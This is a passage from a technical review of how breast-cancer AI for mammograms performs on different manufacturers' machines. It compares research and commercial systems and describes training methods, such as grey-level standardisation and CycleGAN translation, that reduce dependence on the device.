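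The table shows the share of masses each network found at an average of 0.75 false alarms per image. A network's box counted as correct if its overlap with the radiologist's box was more than 10% of the area the two covered together.

| Test images | Women | Lowest of eight networks | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTIMAM, Hologic | About 385 | 90% | 94% | 96% |
| OPTIMAM, Siemens | 65 | 89% | 93% | 97% |
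| OPTIMAM, GE | 45 | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| OPTIMAM, Philips | 208 | 32% | 67% | 80% |
| INbreast, Siemens | 50 | 45% | 72% | 86% |
| BCDR, Siemens | 90 | 45% | 67% | 73% |

Within OPTIMAM, this pattern matches the finding by Hickman and colleagues that training on Hologic images carried over well to Siemens images and badly to GE images. The two studies share a database, so they do not confirm each other independently, but they involve different tasks and networks.

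The GE set has only 83 images and 85 masses, but the losses are too large to blame on chance. The mix of cases does not obviously explain them either. Almost all the GE masses were malignant, as in the training data, and their sizes were similar. At least 28% of the GE masses were in almost entirely fatty breasts, where masses are easier to see, compared with 10% of the Hologic masses.

Accuracy on Hologic images was a poor guide to which networks would fail on GE images. PAA found 93% of masses on Hologic images but 25% on GE images, while VFNet found 94% and 78%. All eight designs are now several years old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but testing a newer network only on familiar machines would be just as poor a guide to how it performs on another manufacturer's.

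The manufacturer's name is also a poor predictor of whether a network will keep its accuracy. Siemens machines produced three of the test sets, and the networks kept their accuracy on only one of them. The images in BCDR, the Portuguese set, came from a Siemens machine called the MammoNovation and are stored with only 256 shades of grey. In BCDR, 55% of the masses were benign and 15% were smaller than 5 millimetres, compared with 9% and under 1% in the Hologic set. Even an improved version of one network found only 28% of the BCDR masses under 5 millimetres, but 96% of those between 20 and 30 millimetres. Many of the small masses it missed had calcifications in or around them, and Garrucho and colleagues think the training data lacked masses of that type.

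Much of BCDR's low score is therefore due to the lesions, whereas the GE and Philips scores are probably due more to the appearance of the images. Standardising the grey levels recovered much of the loss on GE and Philips but none of it on BCDR, which supports this interpretation.

### Foundation models and changes of dataset

A foundation model is a large network trained on a broad collection of images that developers reuse for many tasks. This broad training might make it less sensitive to differences between machines. Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues tested this in *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*, presented at the 2025 MICCAI conference on medical imaging. They kept five foundation models fixed and trained a simple classifier on the features from each, repeating this for each of ten datasets from countries including the US, China,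 Egypt and Lebanon. Seven datasets had usable diagnoses (healthy, benign or malignant), and eight had breast density in four categories.

The figures are F1 scores averaged over datasets. The F1 score combines the share of a category's cases that the classifier finds and the share of its guesses for that category that are right. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Foundation model | Earlier training | Diagnosis, same dataset | Diagnosis, other datasets | Density, same dataset | Density, other datasets |
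|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MammoCLIP | Mammograms | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| GLORIA | Other X-rays | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| CLIP | Images and captions from the internet | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| MedCLIP | Other X-rays | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The large falls in the diagnosis columns are little evidence of differences between mammography machines, because the datasets contained different diagnoses. The Chinese dataset had no healthy women, the Iraqi one had no benign cases, and the Lebanese one had only two malignant images. A classifier trained only on the Chinese data had no "healthy" category to predict, so it would get every healthy woman elsewhere wrong even if all the hospitals used identical machines. The falls for density, where the datasets mostly shared four categories, were much smaller. Some of the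 collections were also scans of old film.

Unlike a within-device AUC, an F1 score can also fall when a device merely shifts the scores.

When the researchers trained one MammoCLIP classifier on all the datasets together, its average F1 was 0.65 for diagnosis and 0.59 for density. These scores don't measure transfer to an unseen dataset, because the classifier had trained on data from every dataset in the test. Each dataset also lacked the same labels in training and testing, so the classifier could rule out "healthy" by recognising an image as Chinese, without using any features of the breast. Some of the 0.65 may therefore come from identifying the dataset rather than the disease.

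### Cancer models in 2026

The largest recent comparison, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), includes cancer but holds out datasets rather than manufacturers. The researchers trained simple classifiers on 15 fixed foundation models. For each task, they trained on one dataset and tested on the others that had suitable labels, from a pool of 15 datasets. On average, the AUC fell by 0.092 for density and for the radiologists' rating of suspicion, but rose by 0.017 for cancer.

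Cancer detection did not really improve on unfamiliar images. The average AUC on outside datasets was only about 0.62, which implies about 0.61 on the Australian screening data used for training. Models that are this weak on images from their own training source have little accuracy to lose on others. The outside tests also varied in difficulty. The Vietnamese test, for example, counted only the radiologists' highest level of suspicion as "cancer" and the two lowest as "non-cancer", which left out the doubtful cases in between. The best model, MaMA, averaged 0.718 and the worst 0.526.

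No experiment from 2026 appears to have trained a cancer model on some manufacturers and tested it on another with a control like Hickman and colleagues' GE model. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* (Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun, 2026) compared five networks across four countries, so the machines and the women changed together. Its source dataset was CBIS-DDSM, a collection of scanned film, on which foundation models made for mammography did no better than an ordinary network. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) is another study of breast density rather than cancer.

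### From poor transfer to a shortcut

A fall in accuracy on a new device proves that the model transfers poorly to those images, but it does not prove why. One possible cause is that the model had learned a shortcut. Germani and colleagues suggest something close to this when they say that their classifiers may have overfitted to the characteristics of each dataset.

Even a network that relies on real signs of disease may fail on another manufacturer's images, because those signs may look different. For example, a network that has learned how calcium specks look at a Hologic detector's pixel size may miss them at GE's.

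In Hickman and colleagues' experiment, a shortcut based on the manufacturer is almost impossible. The Hologic model was trained only on Hologic mammograms, so the manufacturer could not help it predict breast density. The same is true of the mass detectors. The density model could still have used a subtler shortcut, because dense breasts tend to need a higher exposure. It could have judged density partly from the noise that goes with each exposure on a Hologic machine, and that cue might mislead it on GE images.

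A device shortcut does not usually lower the AUC within a single device, because raising every score on that device by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged. The within-device AUC falls only if learning the shortcut also kept the model from learning the real signs of cancer.

Pictures of a model's features also don't reliably show how well it will transfer. GLORIA transferred no better than MammoCLIP, even though MammoCLIP's features grouped visibly by dataset and GLORIA's did not. Nguyen and colleagues found that features still grouped visibly by dataset even in the models that transferred best.

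A better test would be to train the same network on three sets of images from devices A and B, each with the same total numbers of cancers and healthy women.

| Training set | Has the model seen device B? | Does the device predict cancer? |
|---|---|---|
| A only | No | No |
| A and B, with equal cancer rates | Yes | No |
| A and B, with most cancers from B | Yes | Yes |

All three models would then score the same new women, with equal cancer rates on A and B, so differences between patients cannot explain a difference between models. If the second model has a higher AUC on B than the first, the first did worse because the images were unfamiliar. If healthy women on B score higher relative to healthy women on A under the third model than under the second, the third has learned a shortcut. Its pooled AUC should also be lower, but perhaps only slightly, as in the earlier example with equal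 cancer rates.

Each model would need to be trained several times and tested on both devices after each run to show how much the results vary by chance. Hickman and colleagues' Hologic and mixed density models roughly correspond to the first two rows, and the mixed model's better result on GE suggests that unfamiliar images caused the Hologic model's weaker one. Tsue and colleagues' balanced and original models roughly correspond to the last two rows, with country in place of device, and in their case the evidence suggests a shortcut.

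## Commercial systems on different devices: similar ranking, different scores

Companies that sell AI usually train it on images from several manufacturers' devices and license it for a list of devices. Most studies find that a product ranks women about equally well on each device. But its scores often run higher on some devices than on others, so a single threshold can flag nearly five times as many women on one machine as on another.

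### ProFound AI on three devices in Switzerland

Blum and colleagues found that gap in the canton of St. Gallen, where they ran version 3.1 of ProFound AI on 22,673 screening examinations from 2022 and 2023. Six sites had taken the images on three devices, all covered by the product's licence. In 130 of the examinations, the woman had cancer. Radiologists had found 115 of these cancers at screening, and the other 15 were found within a year.

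The AI decided alone in this simulation, so every examination it flagged counted as a recall. The researchers chose the threshold with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), first for all examinations together and then for each device.

| | Siemens Inspiration | Philips L50 | GE Pristina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
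| Median score, all examinations | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| **Common threshold** | **23** | **23** | **23** |
| Flagged | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Specificity | 76.9% | 95.4% | 77.6% |
| **Device's own threshold** | **37** | **16** | **30** |
| Flagged | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
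| Specificity | 87.6% | 92.0% | 83.1% |

Scores on the Siemens and GE devices were similar, while two thirds of the Philips examinations scored 4 or less. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the women's age, breast density, family history, earlier breast surgery and whether it was their first screen, with an average score of 6.4 on the Philips device, 15.8 on the GE and 16.6 on the Siemens. At the common threshold of 23, the AI missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, but only 4 of the 82 found on the other two devices.

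Giving each device its own threshold cut the share of flagged examinations from 18.6% to 12.7%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the Siemens device, where the AI flagged about 1,250 fewer women. On the Philips device it flagged about 200 more. The number of cancers flagged hardly changed, rising from 109 to 111 of the 130, with four more on the Philips device and two fewer on the Siemens. The main benefit was therefore a lower workload, although 12.7% is still twice the 6.3% of examinations that the programme's radiologists now discuss in a consensus conference.

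Neither the programme nor its radiologists knew at first that the scores differed so much. Blum and colleagues worry that a low score could lead a radiologist to dismiss a suspicious finding. Half of the cancers found at screening on the Philips device scored 28 or less. Such a score would not look alarming to a radiologist used to Siemens images, where the best threshold was 37.

The researchers work at the University of St. Gallen and a regional cancer league, not at iCAD. An iCAD executive told them that the product's roughly 6 million training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. This fits their suspicion that the product was trained on too few Philips images, but iCAD has not published a detailed breakdown, so outsiders cannot check this.

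The study also leaves out the most extreme kind of device problem, a machine that is incompatible with the AI. One site's machine was incompatible until September 2023, and the researchers excluded all 4,256 of its examinations.

### Was the ranking worse on the Philips device?

Blum and colleagues conclude that the AI performed poorly on the Philips device even with its own threshold, and that programmes may have to stop using AI on some devices. Sensitivity was 77.1% on the Philips device, compared with 87.8% and 90.5% on the other two, but the three thresholds also flag different shares of women. The Philips threshold flags only 8.4%, about half the GE figure, and a lower threshold would have caught more cancers if any of the missed ones scored just below 16.

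The Youden index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so maximizing it does not ensure equal sensitivity across devices. On the Philips device, the threshold that maximized it happened to have high specificity. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% for Philips, 86.8% for GE and 87.7% for Siemens, a much smaller difference than in sensitivity alone.

A rough calculation also gives similar AUCs for the three devices. It assumes that the scores of cancers and non-cancers follow bell curves of equal width on some scale, so that one pair of sensitivity and specificity values determines the AUC. The results at the common threshold of 23 imply an AUC of 0.93 on all three devices, and those at the separate thresholds imply 0.94 for Philips and 0.95 for the other two. The Swiss results therefore fit a downward shift in the Philips scores about as well as they fit a worse ranking.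 With 35 cancers on the Philips device, the data cannot rule out either explanation.

The results with separate thresholds probably overstate accuracy somewhat, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations. Raising a threshold can improve specificity without missing more cancers until it passes the score of a woman with cancer, so the highest Youden index always falls on such a woman's score. On the GE device, thresholds of 23 and 30 catch the same 19 of 21 cancers, and 30 presumably gave the highest index because one of those women scored exactly 30. A similar woman next year might score 28 and be missed. The researchers had too few cancers to set some aside for testing. They got similar figures from 10,000 random resamples of the data, but resampling the same 130 cancers can't replace testing on new ones.

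Each site used one device at a time, so differences between devices could also reflect differences between sites. More than the AI's performance may have varied. Without AI, radiologists found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations on the Philips device and 3.9 on the GE, and 12 of the 15 cancers that appeared within a year followed a Siemens examination. Blum and colleagues have no clear explanation for the differences in detection, which may be due to chance because there were so few cancers. One site changed its device during the study. Comparing its scores before and after the change would have held the site constant, but the researchers grouped the examinations by device.

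### Three products and borrowed thresholds in Sweden

Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested Lunit INSIGHT MMG, Vara and Therapixel's MammoScreen on images from VAI.B, a Swedish platform for checking AI on past examinations. The images came from 7,790 examinations of women who developed cancer within three years and 38,509 of women who did not, all between 2008 and April 2019. The Östergötland region used Philips machines, while Södermanland and Västmanland used GE. The researchers are mainly from Swedish universities and hospitals, with one at the company Sectra and none at the three AI developers. They call the products AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3 without revealing which is which.

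Each product had a separate threshold for each manufacturer's images, set so that the AI would detect as many cancers as the radiologists had. The threshold for one manufacturer was then applied to images from the other. The percentages are changes relative to using the threshold for the images' own manufacturer.

| | AI-1 | AI-2 | AI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Philips threshold on GE images** | | | |
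| Cancers detected | −30% | −13% | −33% |
| False positive rate | −78% | −39% | −70% |
| **GE threshold on Philips images** | | | |
| Cancers detected | +33% | +11% | +33% |
| False positive rate | +442% | +63% | +436% |

A rise of 442% means that more than five times as many healthy women are flagged. If the right threshold flagged 3 in 100 healthy women, the borrowed one would flag about 16. The borrowed threshold would also detect more cancers, which might justify the extra false alarms, but the programme would not have chosen that trade-off.

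All three products needed a higher threshold on Philips images than on GE images, the opposite of what Blum and colleagues found with ProFound. Philips images may have scored higher in Sweden, but the thresholds also depend on the radiologists. If radiologists in the Philips region found a smaller share of the cancers, the AI could have matched them with a higher threshold even if its scores were the same everywhere.

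A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no threshold. Schurz and colleagues made one test set with cancers imaged on Philips machines and healthy women imaged on GE machines, and another with the machines swapped. All three products had a higher AUC on the first set than on the full data, and a lower one on the second. This is good evidence that cancers scored higher on Philips images, but it does not prove that healthy women did too, because higher scores for the cancers alone would produce the same pattern.

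Ranking also differed by manufacturer, with each product having a significantly higher AUC on Philips images than on GE images. Schurz and colleagues rule out differences between the women as the main cause because age, breast density and the proportion of cancers were similar across the sites. But all the Philips images came from one region, so comparing Philips with GE also means comparing that region's clinics with those in the other two regions.

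The AIs' AUCs differed significantly between Södermanland and Västmanland, even though both used GE machines. The researchers think this is probably because machine models and software versions were unevenly divided between the women with cancer and the healthy women. If so, part of the difference could come from a flaw in the test set rather than the AI.

Thresholds also transferred poorly between years. When the researchers set them using cancers from 2015–2019 and applied them to the whole period, the false positive rate rose by between 87% and 130%. When they used cancers from 2008–2012 instead, it changed by between −13% and +6%. Schurz and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to different machines and software in the two periods, although the radiologists' performance may also have changed.

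### Two studies that report stable performance

Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* that Transpara 1.6.0 works equally well on different manufacturers' machines. They tested it on 17,777 examinations from 2018, all from one European institution that used both a Siemens Inspiration and a Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Using a single institution is a strength because the women examined on the two machines were similar, with median ages of 58 and 57 and the same median breast thickness.

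| | Siemens | Hologic |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 12,125 | 5,652 |
| Cancers | 81 | 33 |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Median score (scale of 1 to 10) | 5.83 | 4.86 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 10 | 90.1% | 81.8% |
| Specificity at a threshold of 10 | 86.4% | 89.7% |

The AUCs are almost identical, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.07, so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible. The data therefore do not establish Riveira-Martin and colleagues' conclusion that the product's accuracy does not depend on the machine.

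The scores did depend on the machine. The AI flagged 13.6% of healthy women on the Siemens and 10.3% on the Hologic. With more than 17,000 healthy women, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in sensitivity is much less certain. The AI detected 73 of 81 cancers on the Siemens and 27 of 33 on the Hologic, so three more detections on the Hologic would have closed it. Still, both gaps are in the direction that a modest upward shift in scores on the Siemens would produce.

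The study's p-values for differences in AUC are hard to trust because they all lie between 0.47 and 0.51, however large the difference. On the Hologic machine, for example, the AUC was 0.85 at lower radiation doses and 0.96 at higher doses. The confidence interval for that difference (0.003 to 0.23) excludes zero, so a correct test would normally give a p-value below 0.05. The dose result rests on only 33 cancers and could reflect breast thickness, since thicker breasts get higher doses. Still, it is a reason not to treat the study as proof that imaging conditions make no difference.

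The paper lists no affiliation with ScreenPoint Medical, the developer of Transpara. One researcher was at another company, Nicolab, and had been the lead author of several earlier evaluations of Transpara. The examinations included no information on cancers that appeared between screens, so any examination in which the radiologists missed a cancer counted as healthy.

The second, much larger study, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023), covers 275,900 examinations from the UK and Hungary between 2009 and 2019. It evaluates Mia 2.0, a Kheiron Medical Technologies product that gives only "recall" or "no recall". Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, so the study is not independent, but an outside research organisation planned and carried out the main statistical analysis, which reduces the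 scope for choosing favourable results.

| Centre | Manufacturer | AI sensitivity | AI specificity | First human reader's sensitivity | First human reader's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham, UK | GE | 76.9% | 89.6% | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Leeds, UK | Hologic | 79.9% | 89.2% | 81.0% | 95.0% |
| Lincolnshire, UK | Siemens | 77.3% | 89.9% | 76.7% | 96.4% |
| MaMMa, Hungary | IMS Giotto | 85.7% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 95.4% |

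The AI's results at the three UK centres are very close, and each is based on several hundred cancers. The AI's specificity varied less than the human readers'. This is the best evidence that a product can perform consistently on different manufacturers' machines.

It is less clear how Kheiron achieved this. Sharma and colleagues write that the company set the product's "decision thresholds" in advance on other women's examinations, but they do not say whether each manufacturer had its own. If each did, the similar results would reflect well-chosen thresholds rather than naturally comparable scores. The researchers made sure that none of the women in the study had contributed to the AI's development, but other women from the same hospitals and machines may have.

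The Hungarian figures differ more, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to regional differences rather than the machine. This is plausible because the Hungarian centre screened women every two years instead of three, started at a younger age and recalled 9.2% of them, compared with 3.8% in the UK. It also counted cancers that appeared within two years of screening instead of three, which leaves out some that are hard to find. But the study included IMS Giotto machines only in Hungary, so it cannot separate the effect of the machine from that of the country.

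The paper's main result comes from a simulation in which the AI replaced the second of two human readers. Double reading with AI was at most slightly worse than ordinary double reading at every centre, and better on some measures. This result is useful for deciding how to use the product, but it is a weak test of the AI's consistency because human readers settle the disagreements. The share of examinations that needed such a decision rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. If the AI flagged too many healthy women on one device, this would mostly increase the number of these decisions without changing the final recall rate much.

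### Newer results from national programmes

The largest comparison by manufacturer comes from Norway. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran Vara 2.8 on images from ten centres. The 7,789 cancers include those that appeared within two years of a clear screen. None of the researchers lists an affiliation with Vara.

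| Machine | Examinations | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens Inspiration | 599,358 | 0.927 (0.923–0.932) |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 237,105 | 0.921 (0.914–0.929) |
| Philips L50 | 71,087 | 0.900 (0.884–0.916) |
| GE SenoClaire | 109,658 | 0.895 (0.882–0.907) |

With this many cancers, the difference between Siemens and GE is too large to be due to chance. The AI put about 10 in 100 pairs of women in the wrong order on GE machines and about 7 in 100 on Siemens machines. That difference is small compared with the gaps in research models tested on a manufacturer whose images they had not been trained on.

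The machine may not be the cause of the differences between manufacturers. AUCs for the ten centres ranged from 0.896 to 0.937, a spread slightly wider than that between manufacturers, and only one centre used Philips. The centres also worked differently. Radiologists at one sent 4.6% of examinations to a consensus meeting, while those at another sent 12.7%. Hovda and colleagues set the AI's thresholds for the whole programme by flagging a fixed percentage of all examinations. This can hide a large imbalance between devices, as it would have in St. Gallen.

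In the UK, Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system performed similarly on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. Google staff built the system and led the study. The researchers set a separate threshold for each of the five screening services. Two services used only Hologic machines and one used only Siemens, so the separate thresholds may have compensated for some of the difference between manufacturers.

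The larger gap was between two Hologic models. The AI would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. Only 4,692 examinations came from the newer model, but that is more than enough to establish a difference in recall rate. But if the newer model was more common at services with lower thresholds, some of the gap would come from the thresholds.

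Trials and programmes that use AI in real decisions seldom focus on this question. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose radiologists used AI with about 202,000 whose radiologists did not. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were almost equal. These results are encouraging for the programme as a whole, but they combine 12 sites, so the AI could have flagged too many women at one site and too few at another without the totals showing it.

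### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Product | Ranking | Scores or flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues | ProFound AI 3.1 | Unclear for Philips | Much lower on Philips than on Siemens or GE |
| Schurz and colleagues | Lunit, Vara 2.1, MammoScreen | Better on Philips than on GE | Higher threshold needed on Philips |
| Riveira-Martin and colleagues | Transpara 1.6.0 | Similar on Siemens and Hologic | Somewhat higher on Siemens |
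| Sharma and colleagues | Mia 2.0 | Not measured | Similar on three manufacturers in the UK |
| Hovda and colleagues | Vara 2.8 | Slightly worse on Philips and GE | Not compared |
| Kelly and colleagues | Google 1.2 | Similar on three manufacturers | More recalls on a newer Hologic model |

The results conflict most for Philips devices. The Swedish results show that Philips images are not simply harder for AI and do not always score low. A programme therefore cannot predict from the manufacturer alone whether scores will rise or fall.

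Sensitivities from different studies are not comparable either, because the length of follow-up varied. In Schurz and colleagues' data, the same radiologists had a sensitivity of 93% with one year of follow-up and 54% with three. Only comparisons within a study can show an effect of the device, and even those usually mix it with other effects.

**The product** is the easiest cause to isolate, because the Swedish researchers ran three products on the same images. Borrowing a threshold raised the false positive rate on Philips images by 442% for one product and 63% for another. The machines and the women were the same for both products, so they can't explain the difference. The developer of AI-2 may have used more varied training images or adjusted the scores for each manufacturer, but we can't tell from the study. The Swiss researchers used a fourth product, so the opposite results for Philips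 may be due to how much each developer had trained on Philips images.

Versions of one product may differ too. All three products tested in Sweden, including Vara 2.1, ranked women better on Philips images than on GE images. In Norway, Vara 2.8 had nearly the same AUC for both manufacturers. The new version could explain the difference, but the clinics were different too. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, notes that several did not report which version they had tested.

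The two Hologic models in the UK suggest that the machine model can matter as much as the manufacturer. The GE machines were Pristinas in Switzerland and SenoClaires in Norway. But the model cannot fully explain the Philips results, because the Philips L50 had nearly the same AUC as the GE SenoClaire in Norway.

The machine's software is a likely cause of the differences between Swedish regions and years, though neither comparison isolates its effect. The Scottish upgrade is stronger evidence because the AI's flags roughly tripled when the software changed on machines already in use.

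The effect of the site is harder to separate from that of the device. Clinics position breasts differently, choose different doses and employ different radiologists. In the Swiss and Swedish data, and in most of the British and Norwegian data, a change of manufacturer was also a change of clinic. Riveira-Martin and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using one institution and still found higher scores on one machine, though the shift was far smaller than in the Swiss data.

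Differences between the women screened probably explain little of the Swiss gap, as average ages on the three devices differed by less than a year and the adjusted scores remained far apart. Age could matter a great deal elsewhere. When Schurz and colleagues set thresholds using only women aged 40 to 49 and applied them to everyone, the false positive rate rose by 130% to 232%. AI-2, the product least affected by the manufacturer, was the most affected by age. A clinic that screens much younger women than average may therefore need its own threshold even if it uses the same machines as other clinics.

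## Training a model to depend less on the device

A clinic that buys an AI can usually change only the threshold, but the developer can also change the training. The simplest methods change which examinations the network trains on. More complex ones penalise the network for keeping information about the device. Each method assumes something about how devices and cancers differ, and can make the model worse if that assumption is wrong.

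### Sampling so that every device has the same cancer rate

Suppose device A supplied 10,000 examinations with 100 cancers, and device B supplied 1,000 with 300. To stop the device from predicting cancer, the developer can fill every training batch with equal numbers of cancers and healthy women from each device. Alternatively, the developer can keep all the examinations and multiply each one's training error by

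weight = *P*(*y*) / *P*(*y* | *d*),

where *P*(*y*) is the share of diagnosis *y* that the developer wants on every device and *P*(*y* | *d*) is its actual share on device *d*. With a target of 10% cancers, each cancer on A counts 10 times and each cancer on B a third of a time.

To use balancing, the developer only needs to know the device and diagnosis for each examination, and to have some examinations with cancer and some without from each device. When Tsue and colleagues balanced their data by country, the AUC rose in both countries, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. One drawback is that balancing can repeat some examinations more than others. In the example, if both devices supply equal numbers of cancers, the network sees each cancer from A three times as often as each cancer from B, so it may memorise the 100 women with cancer from A. Balancing also doesn't correct for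 cues that nobody recorded.

Drawing the same number of examinations from each source does not equalise their cancer rates. Yang and colleagues trained their network, MammoDG, on batches of 12 breasts, four from each of three datasets. Malignant cases made up 45% of the training data in one dataset, 71% in another and 19% in the third. If the draws within each dataset were random, ranking the training cases only by their dataset's cancer rate would give an AUC of 0.73.

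### Training on more manufacturers

Adding labelled examinations from other manufacturers to the training data is the most direct way to prepare a model for their devices. It can also help on a device that is still missing from the data, if that device resembles one that is included. It does not guarantee the best result on every device. Hickman and colleagues' density model trained on a mix of manufacturers did best on Siemens images, but it did worse on GE images than a model trained only on GE.

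Companies already do this on a large scale. MammoScreen's developer trained version 2.2 on more than 300,000 mammograms from Hologic, GE, Fuji, Philips and IMS Giotto machines, according to *Dual-modality CAD for breast cancer screening*. The paper's evaluation used only Hologic images, so it doesn't test whether the variety made the product consistent across machines. MammoScreen was also one of the three products in the Swedish study by Schurz and colleagues, and all three needed different thresholds for GE and Philips. If the version in that study had similar training data, training on images from both manufacturers did not make its scores comparable.

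That result is unsurprising, because ordinary training rewards a network for separating women with cancer from healthy women but does not require equal scores on two devices. If cancer is more common among the added images, training also rewards the network for giving different scores on the two devices.

### Standardising and perturbing the images

A developer who cannot obtain another manufacturer's images can try to remove the differences in appearance between manufacturers, or vary the training images so much that the network stops relying on those differences. Garrucho and colleagues compared several such techniques on Deformable DETR, the best of their eight mass detectors, which they had trained only on Hologic images.

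Intensity scale standardisation was the most effective single technique among those that kept the original network. The software first learns a typical distribution of greys from the training images and marks certain points on it. It then stretches or compresses each section of every new image's grey range until the same points line up. Unlike simple scaling to 0–1, this can correct a manufacturer's overall contrast curve.

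The other techniques change the training images or the network's features. Cutout deletes random squares, here of one or two pixels. RandConv applies random filters that alter fine texture but keep larger shapes. MixStyle blends the average and spread of the network's features between two images. The table gives the percentage of masses found at an average of 0.75 false alarms per image. The last column summarises performance between 0 and 1 false alarms per image, and a perfect score is 1.

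| Technique | Hologic | Siemens | GE | Philips | INbreast | BCDR | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 96 | 77 | 80 | 86 | 73 | 0.79 |
| Standardised greys | 94 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 97 | 73 | 0.86 |
| Cutout | 95 | 96 | 84 | 83 | 89 | 67 | 0.82 |
| RandConv | 94 | 96 | 81 | 79 | 79 | 66 | 0.77 |
| MixStyle | 93 | 95 | 84 | 83 | 89 | 68 | 0.81 |
| Standardised greys, Cutout and MixStyle | 95 | 97 | 95 | 90 | 100 | 73 | 0.88 |

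Standardising the grey levels barely reduced performance on Hologic images. The figures for the combination are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose its parts after seeing how each had performed on the same test images.

Adding variation can also make a model perform worse. RandConv lowered average performance, and two other changes to the greys, histogram equalisation and inversion, harmed performance so much that the researchers left out the results. They suspect that the altered images looked too unrealistic to be useful.

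Standardising images so that their greys have a similar distribution may hide a real difference between breasts, because a dense breast contains more tissue that appears bright than a fatty one. This seems to do little harm when the task is to find a mass, but it could do more harm to a model that estimates density or future risk.

Garrucho and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a few labelled images from the new source. They used 20% of each dataset, or about 17 images for GE. Without the other techniques, fine-tuning raised the network's average area from 0.70 to 0.76 on GE and from 0.68 to 0.78 on Philips, but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.82 on Siemens. When added to all three techniques in the last row of the table, fine-tuning slightly reduced performance on GE and Philips. It improved performance only on BCDR, the dataset with unusual masses, from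 0.66 to 0.80. Fine-tuning therefore helped most with lesions that were new to the network, while standardisation helped most when only the look of the images differed.

### Translating images into another manufacturer's style

A generator can go further and redraw a Hologic mammogram so that it looks like a GE one. The developer then trains on both versions with the same diagnosis. CycleGAN, a widely used method, does not need pictures of the same breast from both machines. It trains one generator, *G*, to turn images from A into images in the style of B, and another, *H*, to do the reverse. Two further networks try to tell translated images from real ones. The generators' objective is to minimise

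realism errors + *λ* × [ |*H*(*G*(*a*)) − *a*| + |*G*(*H*(*b*)) − *b*| ],

averaged over images *a* from A and *b* from B. The realism errors are large when the two checking networks can spot the translations. The second part requires an image to return to its original form after a trip to the other style and back, and *λ* sets how much that matters.

The main danger is that the generators may add or remove tumours, because the realism errors compare whole collections of images. Suppose 1% of the images from A and 30% of those from B show a tumour. A faithful translation of A into B's style would contain tumours in only 1% of images, so the checking network could recognise the collection as fake. The generator can reduce its error by adding tumours to healthy breasts or, in the other direction, by erasing them. The return trip does not fully prevent this, because the first generator may leave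 faint traces in the image from which the second can restore the original.

If the generator adds a tumour to a healthy breast, the image is still labelled healthy, and if it erases a cancer, the image is still labelled cancer. These mismatches push the network to use other cues. Matching the cancer rates before training the generator makes these errors less likely but doesn't protect small details. Yang and colleagues warn that CycleGAN can cause unexpected changes in tiny areas of tissue.

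### Contrastive learning across styles

Contrastive learning uses altered images to train the network to produce similar features for two versions of the same breast image and different features for breasts with different diagnoses. Li and colleagues used CycleGAN to make the second version in a method published in 2021. Garrucho and colleagues note that the method's evaluation used a single measure of accuracy and no significance tests.

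MammoDG avoids redrawing the image by applying MixStyle to the network's features. For a feature map *F* from one image and *F′* from another,

*F*(mixed) = *s* × (*F* − mean of *F*) / (spread of *F*) + *m*,

where *m* is a random blend of the two means and *s* is the same blend of the two spreads. If one image has a mean of 10 and a spread of 2, the other has a mean of 20 and a spread of 4, and the blend is half and half, then *m* is 15 and *s* is 3. A value of 12 in the first image, one spread above its mean, becomes 18, one spread above the new mean. The pattern within the image survives, but its overall level and contrast change.

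The network then picks out the most suspicious patch of each image. For a malignant patch *i*, the contrastive penalty is

−log [ exp(*hᵢ* · *h̄ᵢ* / *τ*) / ( exp(*hᵢ* · *h̄ᵢ* / *τ*) + Σⱼ exp(*hᵢ* · *hⱼ* / *τ*) ) ].

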